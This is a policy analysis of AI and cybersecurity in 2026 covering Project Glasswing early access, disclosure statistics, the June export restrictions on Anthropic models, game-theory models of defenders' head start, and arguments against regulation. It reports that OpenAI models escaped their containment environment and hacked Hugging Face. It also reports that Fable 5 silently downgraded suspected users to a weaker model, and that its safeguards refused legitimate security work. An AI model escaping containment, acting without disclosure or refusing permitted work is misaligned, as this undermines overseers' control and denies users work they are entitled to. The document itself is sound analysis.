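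Lim and colleagues think the hard part is now deciding what to prove. They propose test programs that can make every permitted sequence of calls to a library, and have published them for 29 libraries. Nobody has proved these yet, and doing so will be harder because the proofs must cover sequences of any length. The group has worked on random testing for a decade and is promoting its own alternative, but its example is easy to check and the gap it identifies is real. A public programme could reasonably pay experts to write such test programs for the most important libraries and leave the proofs to AI. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, from the newsletter astrangeattractor, suggests starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and only where there is a concrete plan for people to adopt the verified version.

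### Whose money, and for which code

Public money may replace private money. If the government spends $100 million on open-source security and companies respond by cutting $60 million, the code gets only $40 million of extra work. This is most likely for projects that already have rich sponsors, such as the Linux kernel. It is much less likely for neglected libraries, because companies spend too little on them to cut much. A government could make its money conditional on a contribution from industry, as Bradley and Sastry suggest, but the condition adds nothing if a company would have given the same amount anyway.

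Choosing the libraries is harder. Bradley and Sastry look for code with many dependent products, few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation. The last two criteria conflict, because a project with only one volunteer is unlikely to have thorough tests. An AI model can write new tests by recording what the old code does, but then the tests will include the old code's mistakes as expected behavior.

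Popularity is also a poor guide to importance, as NotPetya showed when it spread through a Ukrainian accounting program. Officials would do better to ask hospitals and utilities what they run, but many of these organizations do not know which components are inside the products they use. Relying on the NSA for advice may also cause trouble. The agency knows a lot about which code foreign spies attack, but it keeps some flaws secret for its own use, so maintainers may question its motives if it recommends fixing a particular library later.

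A programme can be useful without choosing perfectly which code to fix. It can start with libraries that appear on every list of critical software and move to others as its staff learn more. The risk is that it never moves on from those first libraries, which are the most likely to attract private help anyway.

### Closed code and orphaned equipment

Most medical devices, industrial controllers and office programs contain closed code, which only the maker can read and change, so neither plan can repair it directly. Brundage replies that closed products contain many open components, and cites an assessment that 70% of commercially used code comes from open-source libraries. Repairing a library therefore helps closed products too, but only once customers install the fix. Brundage also cites an average of 491 days for hospitals to apply critical security updates to their equipment. At that rate,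 if the image library gets a patch in January and the maker passes it on at once, the average hospital is protected in May of the following year.

An AI assistant could shorten that delay by helping hospital staff test an update. In 2024 ARPA-H started UPGRADE, a programme of more than $50 million to build digital copies of hospital equipment on which software can test patches automatically. Proofs could in principle cover closed-source products too, since Claude's proofs are about the compiled program rather than the source code. But a failed proof only reveals a flaw, and someone with the source code, or with the skill and legal right to alter the compiled program, still has to fix it.

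That leaves isolation or replacement for the X-ray program whose maker closed in 2015. Isolation can work well when developers build it into a product. After Google separated websites from each other inside Chrome, reports of one type of flaw fell from nine to two in six months. But Lbath and colleagues found only government advice to isolate equipment that no longer gets updates, and no measurements of how well this works. DARPA has also funded work on CHERI, a chip design that stops many memory errors in hardware and can protect old C code without a full rewrite. But the hospital would need new machines to use CHERI, and someone would need the source code to adapt the program. A small hospital with an unsupported X-ray server may get more protection from a grant to buy a supported system than from any programme that repairs code.

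## Early access for defenders and limits on releasing models

Deadlines and grants are meant to speed up repairs. Keeping the most capable models away from attackers for a while can also help, by letting defenders find and fix flaws first. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June the US government restricted two newer Anthropic models and one of OpenAI's, and for a time the restrictions kept defenders from using them too.

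### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named twelve launch partners on 7 April: Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations, all unnamed, also got access. All of them could use the model to scan their own software and open-source code. Once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. At those prices, the 100 million tokens AISI allowed for one attempt on its simulated network would cost between $2,500 and $12,500.

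IBM joined Project Glasswing in May. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got the model, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

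The company behind the X-ray program would hardly have met that standard. Independent researchers did not get access either, and Chinese and Russian companies could not, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations spent two months lobbying for a place, and that OpenAI was also vetting defenders for access to its models. In June about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, although Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

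Mythos Preview outperformed public models mainly at exploiting flaws, and a software maker can usually fix a flaw without a working exploit. So withholding the model probably hindered attackers more than it hindered most excluded defenders.

Anthropic widened access later in the year. In August it began offering the security abilities of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through other security companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since 6 October, security professionals with a paid account have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. This lets a hospital's security contractor, for example, apply for a stronger model than the one Apple and Microsoft received in April.

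### What early access achieved

Mosk used the launch of Glasswing as a natural experiment. He compared 13 firms that had access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, over the six months before and after the launch. No Chinese firm could get the model, even after the June expansion. The comparison relies on the assumption that, without Mythos Preview, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate. They had grown at the same rate in the months before the launch, and when Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

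Vulnerability disclosures by the firms with access rose about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more a month on top of 29 for the average firm. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier number. The increase included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. After the launch, the number of published flaws found by the average firm's own staff rose from about 4 to 32 a month.

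Two of Mosk's checks give smaller effects. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms outside China, and this effect is harder to distinguish from chance. That comparison had to stop in May because some of the 26 may have gained access afterward, so it misses the summer, when disclosures were highest. The other check accounts for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released publicly in February that Chinese firms also could not use. This reduces the effect of Mythos Preview to about 60%. The effect of Opus 4.6 is nearly as large, though some of it may come from partners who were already testing Mythos Preview in March. The doubling therefore probably reflects the Glasswing firms' general advantage in AI, with Mythos Preview accounting for only part of the increase.

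Mosk found no evidence that more reports slowed down repairs. He studied 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, had reported to software makers. Firms with access fixed them as fast as before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, which pass on fixes for open-source code, still took a median of one day.

But both measures leave out flaws that have not yet been fixed. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, while the extra disclosures by Mosk's 13 firms came to about 470 a month. At that rate it would take 21 months to publish 10,000. The comparison is rough, because about 50 organisations contributed to the larger figure, but it suggests a large backlog of unfixed flaws that Mosk could not observe. He also observed only when software makers released fixes, not whether anyone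 installed them.

Outside researchers responded to the new competition by shifting toward other companies' code. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had reported flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They were no more likely to stop working. If this pattern holds, some of the benefit reached companies that never had the model.

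The shift is small in absolute terms. For researchers who had worked mostly on the Glasswing firms' code, it amounts to about one fewer report on that code every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Outsiders as a whole reported roughly three times as many flaws to these firms as before. Most of the increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024, some of whom were probably using public AI models.

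### Why the exploited share fell

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not measurably change, so the drop does not show that early access prevented two thirds of the attacks.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall simply because firms publish more flaws. Suppose firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them. With a better model, the firms then publish 2,200, and attackers again exploit 14. The share drops from 1.4% to 0.64%, or by 55%, although nobody is safer from attack. Disclosures did rise by about 120%, so this dilution could explain most of the fall. The rest is well within the margin of error, because the 95% range around Mosk's estimate runs from almost no fall to the disappearance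 of all such attacks. Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline suggestive.

Any change in the number of exploited flaws is hard to measure because there are so few. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk compared these firms with the 26 large firms outside China, and his estimate of the change is consistent with anything from a fall of two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%.

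The share of flaws that were zero-days, meaning attackers were already using them at publication, fell by about 70%, but this too could happen without any drop in attacks. Many zero-days are found because somebody notices an attack, while a model that scans code mostly finds flaws nobody is using, which lowers the share. If early access were pre-empting attackers, the number of zero-days should fall as well. The Glasswing firms have only about four a month, and attackers had probably prepared most of the first six months' zero-days before April, so a longer study may find an effect.

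The results are more useful as evidence of whether disclosing more flaws helps attackers, since each disclosure tells them where to look. Working exploit code for the firms' flaws appeared in public at about the same rate per flaw as before, but Mosk found no sign that attackers used the additional flaws.

### Voluntary tests before release

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 would give the government its own period of early access. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities by 1 August. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models", the order's term for models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold.

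The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help officials choose the trusted partners who get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. Press reports often wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. A developer could give a model to officials on 1 September, to partners on 1 October and to everyone on 2 October. The order sets no minimum for the partners' head start, although most of the repairs would happen during it.

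Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on them. It also prevents outsiders from checking the threshold and developers from being sure in advance which side of it a model will fall on. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### The restrictions of June 2026

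Ten days after President Trump signed the order, his administration used a different power to restrict two models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected users |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration has approved. The administration lets a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again |
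| 30 June | The administration lifts the export controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, and Mythos 5 returns for US organisations that the government has approved |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Glasswing's members could presumably keep using Mythos Preview.

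The legal basis was export control. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export control powers of this kind. US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may be why the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone.

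It is uncertain whether the order would have survived a lawsuit. In earlier guidance, the Commerce Department had generally not treated letting customers use software over the internet as exporting it. But the no-licensing clause in Trump's order was not an obstacle, because it provides only that section 3 does not authorise licensing and leaves powers under other laws unchanged.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had reported it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The researchers had essentially asked the model to read some code and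 fix any flaws. Anthropic said this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find.

Most of what is publicly known about the reason comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said little more than that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". If Anthropic's description is right, the jailbreak was a request that defenders make every day. A safeguard strict enough to refuse it would also stop people from repairing their own software. Anthropic's Dianne Penn had already told Axios that Fable 5's safeguards would turn away some legitimate security work.

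Accounts differ on whether the administration requested or ordered the limit on OpenAI. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI said it had restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that officials barred the model's public release. The difference may have been slight in practice, since the administration had shut down a competitor's products two weeks earlier. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not "become the long-term default". Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that this limit also ended at the end of June, although on 1 July the Associated Press reported an end only to the restrictions on Anthropic.

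There is no public evidence that the restrictions prevented an attack, and they clearly hindered defenders. For two weeks, nobody outside Anthropic could use Mythos 5 to find or repair flaws. On 26 June, some US companies became the first to regain access (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026), while defenders in other countries kept waiting.

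The episode also made developers' cooperation with the government less voluntary in practice. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Developers can still legally decline to take part in section 3's framework, but they now know that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market in an evening.

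### Approval before release

Some officials wanted a permanent system instead. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, called for an approval process similar to the one for new drugs, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Other members of the administration suggested strict licences.

Drug approval is slow compared with progress in AI. The Food and Drug Administration aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in ten months. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would more than quadruple during such a review. By the time defenders got an approved model, attackers might have something better from a country without such a rule. Regulators could avoid part of this problem with a compulsory version of Glasswing, letting selected defenders use a model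 during the review, much as some seriously ill patients can get drugs before approval.

The standard of proof would be harder to settle. Unlike a drug, a model has to remain safe when people are trying to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. If so, a rule that required proof of safety would block every capable model, so the regulator would have to decide how much misuse to accept and how to measure it.

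Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that licensing could hold back American companies, and that a process with unclear rules may reward good relations with the White House more than safe products. Licensing would also fail to address the dangers of models that companies use internally and never release. They recommend voluntary reviews by CAISI, which has most of the government's AI expertise, and a larger CAISI staff to conduct them. They expect Congress will eventually need to pass a law but think a major one is unlikely in 2026.

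Anthropic's position is closer to Hassett's than its anger in June might suggest. The company says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. It objected to losing a product with hundreds of millions of users over spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The June restrictions are a good argument for agreeing on the technical grounds in advance, whether reviews are voluntary or compulsory.

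### How long a head start has to be

Early access protects people only if they install the fixes before attackers get a similar model. Suppose a software maker with early access finds a flaw on the first day and takes 80 days to release a patch, as the X-ray company did. Suppose also that half of the systems still unpatched install the patch every 30 days after that.

| Attackers get a similar model after | Systems still unpatched |
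|---|---|
| 60 days | 100% |
| 120 days | 40% |
| 168 days | 13% |
| 210 days | 5% |

If the maker needed only 20 days to write and test the patch, 10% of systems would remain unpatched after 120 days, instead of 40%. Faster repair can therefore reduce how long a model's release needs to be delayed. During the patch gap, attackers could also use older models to develop exploits from the patch itself, without waiting for the new model.

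*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out the best head start for defenders. It models an AI developer that chooses how many weeks to withhold a new model from attackers after giving it to defenders. The developer can also release the model publicly with no delay or withhold it from both sides. The defender and attacker then race over each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users take nine weeks to install everywhere. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the patch. Each side can attempt one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

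If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. The team estimated that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit. The attacker therefore needs on average

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks.

The same calculation for the defender, with a week added for releasing the patch, gives these times for a single flaw. It excludes attacks based on the patch.

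| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Claude Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

With equal tools, the attacker wins on average because the attacker has fewer steps to complete, and giving both sides a better model increases that lead. The defender gets ahead only with a better model than the attacker's. In the full game, early access for defenders reduces attacks by about a fifth compared with a public release, and the best head start for defenders with Mythos Preview is about 24 weeks.

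That number deserves little weight, and Landolt and colleagues say they have identified a good strategy, not a precise duration. They got the success rates by asking GPT-5.1 to play five kinds of security expert. They could not measure what a delay costs the developer, so they chose a value from the range in which the best head start in their game is of intermediate length. The recommended time also doubles from 12 weeks to 24 when the game contains two flaws instead of one, and Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws.

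The game also assumes that every user has the patch nine weeks after its release, which is far too optimistic for hospitals. It has no competing developers, and every defender gets the model on the same day. But the central argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Giving both sides the same tool at once tends to favour attackers as long as defenders have more steps to complete than attackers do.

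### Defenders outside the programme

Defenders without early access get the new model when attackers do, if they get it at all. In the table above, they go straight from the first row to the second. The company that makes the X-ray program would start searching its code on the same day as criminals, and by these estimates the criminals would have an exploit three weeks before the company had a patch.

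Organisations without early access still benefit indirectly. A hospital's server may run Windows and dozens of open-source libraries, and Microsoft and the Linux Foundation had access from the start. Early access for two hundred well-chosen organisations can therefore remove flaws from millions of machines, but not from specialised products, whose makers are too small to be chosen and lack the money to search for flaws on the same scale.

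Excluding a country's companies can also hurt their customers elsewhere. Most of the exploited flaws in Mosk's Chinese group were in routers and cameras, which criminals infect and link into large networks. Tenda, whose products have more known flaws than those of any other firm in the group, sells routers in many countries. If its engineers have weaker tools than the people attacking its products, American and European households bear some of the risk. Anthropic could not easily solve this by giving Chinese firms the model, since China's 48-hour reporting rule would require them to send their findings to the government. But Anthropic could let trusted researchers elsewhere use the model to search those products and report the flaws to their makers.

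### When open-weight models catch up

Anthropic and the US government can decide when American models reach the public, but they can't control when others release equally capable models. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Some might release them without safeguards.

Mosk cites an AISI estimate that suggests the time could be shorter. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed on cyber tasks like US models released four to seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, so the estimate dates from that summer or later. A lag of four to seven months from the launch of Glasswing would have ended between early August and early November. In the first table of head starts, the share of systems still without the patch falls from 40% to 5% over that period.

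The estimate covers cyber tasks in general. The lag is probably longer for exploitation, where Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading models in July, but a defender who counted on a full year would be taking a serious risk.

People who have an open-weight model can remove any safeguards its developer added, so Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that a government might rarely approve open-weight models if it vets them as strictly as closed ones. They want CAISI to develop tests that assume the safeguards will fail, so that officials have an alternative to a ban when a worrying model appears.

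A developer cannot recall an open-weight model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June. The US government could ban American companies from publishing such models or running foreign ones on their servers. But criminals abroad who had already downloaded a copy could keep using it, while a small American software company that relied on the same model to check its code would have to stop.

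## The argument against regulating

When the US government cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, some of the sharpest objections came from professional network defenders. Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, called the outcome disastrous. Saxe led AI security work at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, which gives him long experience in the field but also a commercial interest in access to the best models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) made related arguments, as did the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

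Together, the critics claim that attackers already have all the flaws they need, that defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, that limits on models concentrate power, that rules come late and serve the firms that help write them, and that earlier fears about similar tools proved wrong. The critics were writing mainly about limits on models, so whether their claims also count against patching deadlines or public money for repairs is a separate question.

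### Attackers already have enough ways in

Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that most attackers can get what they want by simple means. They send phishing messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file, try passwords stolen from other websites, and use published flaws that owners have not patched. Most of them do not need new flaws, so a model that finds them does little to help. Saxe adds that people expected chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes to bring a flood of fraud and disinformation, but criminals have adopted these tools gradually, even though they are now almost free.

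There is good evidence that attackers rely on old methods. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research in which 75% of completed investigations involved misused identities or access rights. Even hackers linked to governments often use flaws that already have patches, according to the annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which Martin (2026) describes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Lewis thinks Russia, China and other leading powers already succeed so often that a better tool will mostly save them money.

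One of Saxe's readers replied that fraud really had exploded. Americans reported $4.2 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2020 and $20.9 billion in 2025. But losses had already reached about $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only that November. Losses grew by roughly 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, so the figures are poor evidence that AI caused the rise.

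Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025 and opposes much AI regulation, gives a better reply in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026). He argues that attackers rely on tricking people because finding new flaws has been slow and expensive. Suppose a gang can get into a hospital by phishing for $20,000, while a new exploit would cost $500,000. If AI cuts the price of the exploit to $50,000, the gang keeps phishing. If the price falls to $10,000, it switches to the exploit. At a bank with well-trained staff, phishing might cost $400,000, so the gang would switch after the first price cut. Lewis, who doubts that AI will make things much worse overall, also names banks as the most troubling new targets.

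Attackers may also be short of labour. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that are slow to adopt new technology, notes that more flaws exist than attackers have the capacity to exploit. That supports Saxe's premise, but it also means that many badly protected organisations are safe only because nobody has had time to attack them. AI agents could supply that labour, and Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect agents to make it worthwhile to attack the many small systems that criminals used to ignore.

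If attackers rely on old flaws and stolen passwords, withholding a model that finds new flaws will achieve less. But installing existing patches would then matter more, which would strengthen the case for deadlines like CISA's. MalwareTech (2026), the researcher who stopped WannaCry in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* that familiar defences that need no AI stop even the fastest attacks. He notes that self-spreading malware infected millions of machines long before modern AI.

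### Whether attacks have surged

Saxe wrote in June that AI had not produced a surge in successful attacks. He reasoned that if attackers had been waiting for new flaws, breaches would have jumped as soon as AI supplied them.

Data for the first half of 2026 largely supports him. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs rose by 45%. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. However, the median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. Since the number of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed, attackers were probably quicker to exploit flaws that had been public for some months.

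Few of the flaws that AI finds are known to have been used in attacks, though many look dangerous. About half let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine, according to Google data that Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Attackers had used one of the 126 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic's findings.

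But those six months were an easy test of Saxe's claim, because attackers were not supposed to have Mythos Preview at all and Fable 5 was public for only three days before the government intervened. The evidence since then is more mixed. Up to August, Google's analysts counted about two-thirds more newly disclosed and exploited flaws per month than in 2025. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of a flaw's disclosure, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. In the second quarter, 62% of the exploited flaws in Rapid7's data needed no action by a user, up from 53% a year earlier, so attackers may be relying slightly less on users' mistakes.

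It is much harder to say how far AI is responsible. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked. Yet *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (CBS News, 2026) describes a survey in which 84% of ransomware victims said attackers had used AI. In an earlier survey, covered in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026), two-thirds of victims thought AI had made the attacks more effective. Investigators can record AI only when it leaves traces, and a phishing message written by AI looks like any other. Victims mostly have to guess, so the true share could be anywhere between 8% and 84%.

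Counts of "AI-enabled" attacks are even less useful. In February, before Mythos Preview, the security company CrowdStrike said they had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, 2026). Turkey's state news agency gives a rise of 56% for 2026 (Anadolu Ajansı, *Yapay zeka destekli siber saldırılar 2026'da küresel çapta yüzde 56 arttı*, 2026). Such counts go up whenever criminals adopt AI, even if they attack no more often. If a gang carries out 1,000 attacks every year and the number using AI rises from 100 to 156, the count goes up 56% with no additional victims.

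In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is the best-known case of AI breaking into a company, and it was not a criminal attack. In an interview published as ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Saxe blames weak isolation and a lack of monitoring. Limits on public release could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had not yet released the model.

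In early November British officials had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws, although the NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, warned that an "unprecedented rise" in incidents could come within months. Saxe's description of the facts has therefore held up fairly well, but it is weaker as a forecast, and he doesn't present it as one. He told ChinaTalk that criminal gangs are businesses with no reason to adopt AI faster than a consulting firm, and that it is reasonable to assume cybercrime will get a lot worse over the next few years.

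Spies are a harder case. Saxe argues that intruders can't achieve much on a network without occasionally being noticed, so a large hidden increase in intrusions would have left more visible traces. But Lewis expects governments that find flaws with AI to plant hidden code and use it later, perhaps in a war. Intruders who only wait have fewer occasions to be noticed.

### Defenders who can scan first

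The R Street Institute argues that if a bank and an attacker have the same AI model, the bank has the advantage because it can run the model on its own source code and fix what it finds before an attacker gets there. Each repair is also permanent, so the attacker has to keep finding new flaws. Schneier (2026) points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox, and that no attacker can use those flaws against an updated browser.

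Access to the source code does seem to help defenders find serious flaws. In 1,000 AI-run security tests by the company Aikido, those with the full source code found seven times as many critical problems as those with partial access, according to a summary on daily.dev. Aikido sells such tests, and customers who share their code may differ from those who don't. Defenders also lose this advantage with open-source components, which attackers can read just as easily.

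The bank in R Street's example is better placed than most organisations because it has code to scan and people to repair it. Even a real bank buys much of its software, and hospitals and water utilities depend on manufacturers for most repairs.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and the attacker and the owner have equally good AI. Each finds any particular flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. If the owner repairs a share *r* of what it finds, the attacker ends up with

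100 × *p* × (1 − *rp*)

usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Owner repairs all it finds | Owner repairs half | Owner repairs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 99 |

As both sides' models improve, an owner who repairs everything loses at first, then gains once the models can find more than half of the flaws. An owner who repairs half or none never gains from better models. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a similar but more general finding that extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

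The model leaves out the tendency of similar AI systems to find the same flaws, which helps owners who patch, and the new flaws that developers keep adding. It also assumes that the owner repairs a flaw before the attacker can use it. Still, it shows how Saxe can be right about Google and wrong about a small hospital. He himself told ChinaTalk that a regional hospital network may have one IT person and another who picked up some security, and that such organisations are often the victims. Horne expects hackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology on a large scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026).

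Owners who cannot patch their systems could still use AI to watch for intruders. Saxe notes that even the largest technology companies have at most several dozen people monitoring their networks, and thinks thousands of AI agents could do this far better. Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of such agents. The NCSC believes defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can change them, but says this is "not a given" and requires investment. A hospital would need someone to install and pay for the agents, so this version of the argument supports public funding.

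### Who gets the model

R Street mainly objects that tiered access picks winners. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured large, well-known companies, many of them the same. R Street expects that if officials choose who gets access instead, companies will spend money on lawyers and lobbyists that they could have spent on research.

Stimson worries more about power than competition. It notes that when users were suspected of copying its abilities, Fable 5 at first switched them to a weaker model without telling them. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later. The June restrictions followed a public dispute between the company and the government over military use of its models, which raised the suspicion that officials were punishing a critic. Foreign governments also learned that Washington could withdraw American AI overnight, and Stimson thinks some may choose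 Chinese models as a result.

Safeguards also restrict harmless users. ChinaTalk's host was using Fable to prepare the transcript of his interview with Saxe when the system flagged the conversation as cybersecurity-related and moved him to an older model. Saxe wants students, hobbyists and junior engineers to have the best models, because academics and students did much of the early work on automatic testing and exploit research.

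R Street adds that restrictions achieve little because attackers already have comparable tools, but its evidence is uneven. On a benchmark of reproducing known flaws, the public model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. R Street also cites AISLE's experiment with small open models, which only had to recognise flaws in code that AISLE had selected for them. Neither result measures how well models build exploits, where Mythos Preview's lead was largest.

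The strongest answer to R Street is that Anthropic chose the winners without any regulation, since it decided alone who would get Mythos Preview. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that a different company might have released the same model to everyone, and no regulator could have stopped it. It also cites reports that unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview within weeks. It proposes that regulators test models before release and be able to block any that could cause, for example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A law could also require fair criteria for early access, including places for independent researchers. The critics have shown that the choice of who gets access can be arbitrary, but this is true whether a company or an official makes it.

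Ball gives a better reason to limit government involvement. Intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret so they can use them for spying, so officials who control access to the best models could stop companies from finding those flaws. He concludes only that a law should set clear limits on the government's role, not that it should have none.

### Slow rules and missing experts

Saxe has attended AI policy meetings since 2022 and describes them as full of bright national security graduates, AI safety researchers and famous computer scientists, few of whom have ever defended a network. Some of the facts support him. According to Ball, CAISI had a budget of less than $10 million, and the White House fired its newly hired director because he came from Anthropic. If the government rules people out for having worked at an AI company, it will struggle to find people who understand the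 models.

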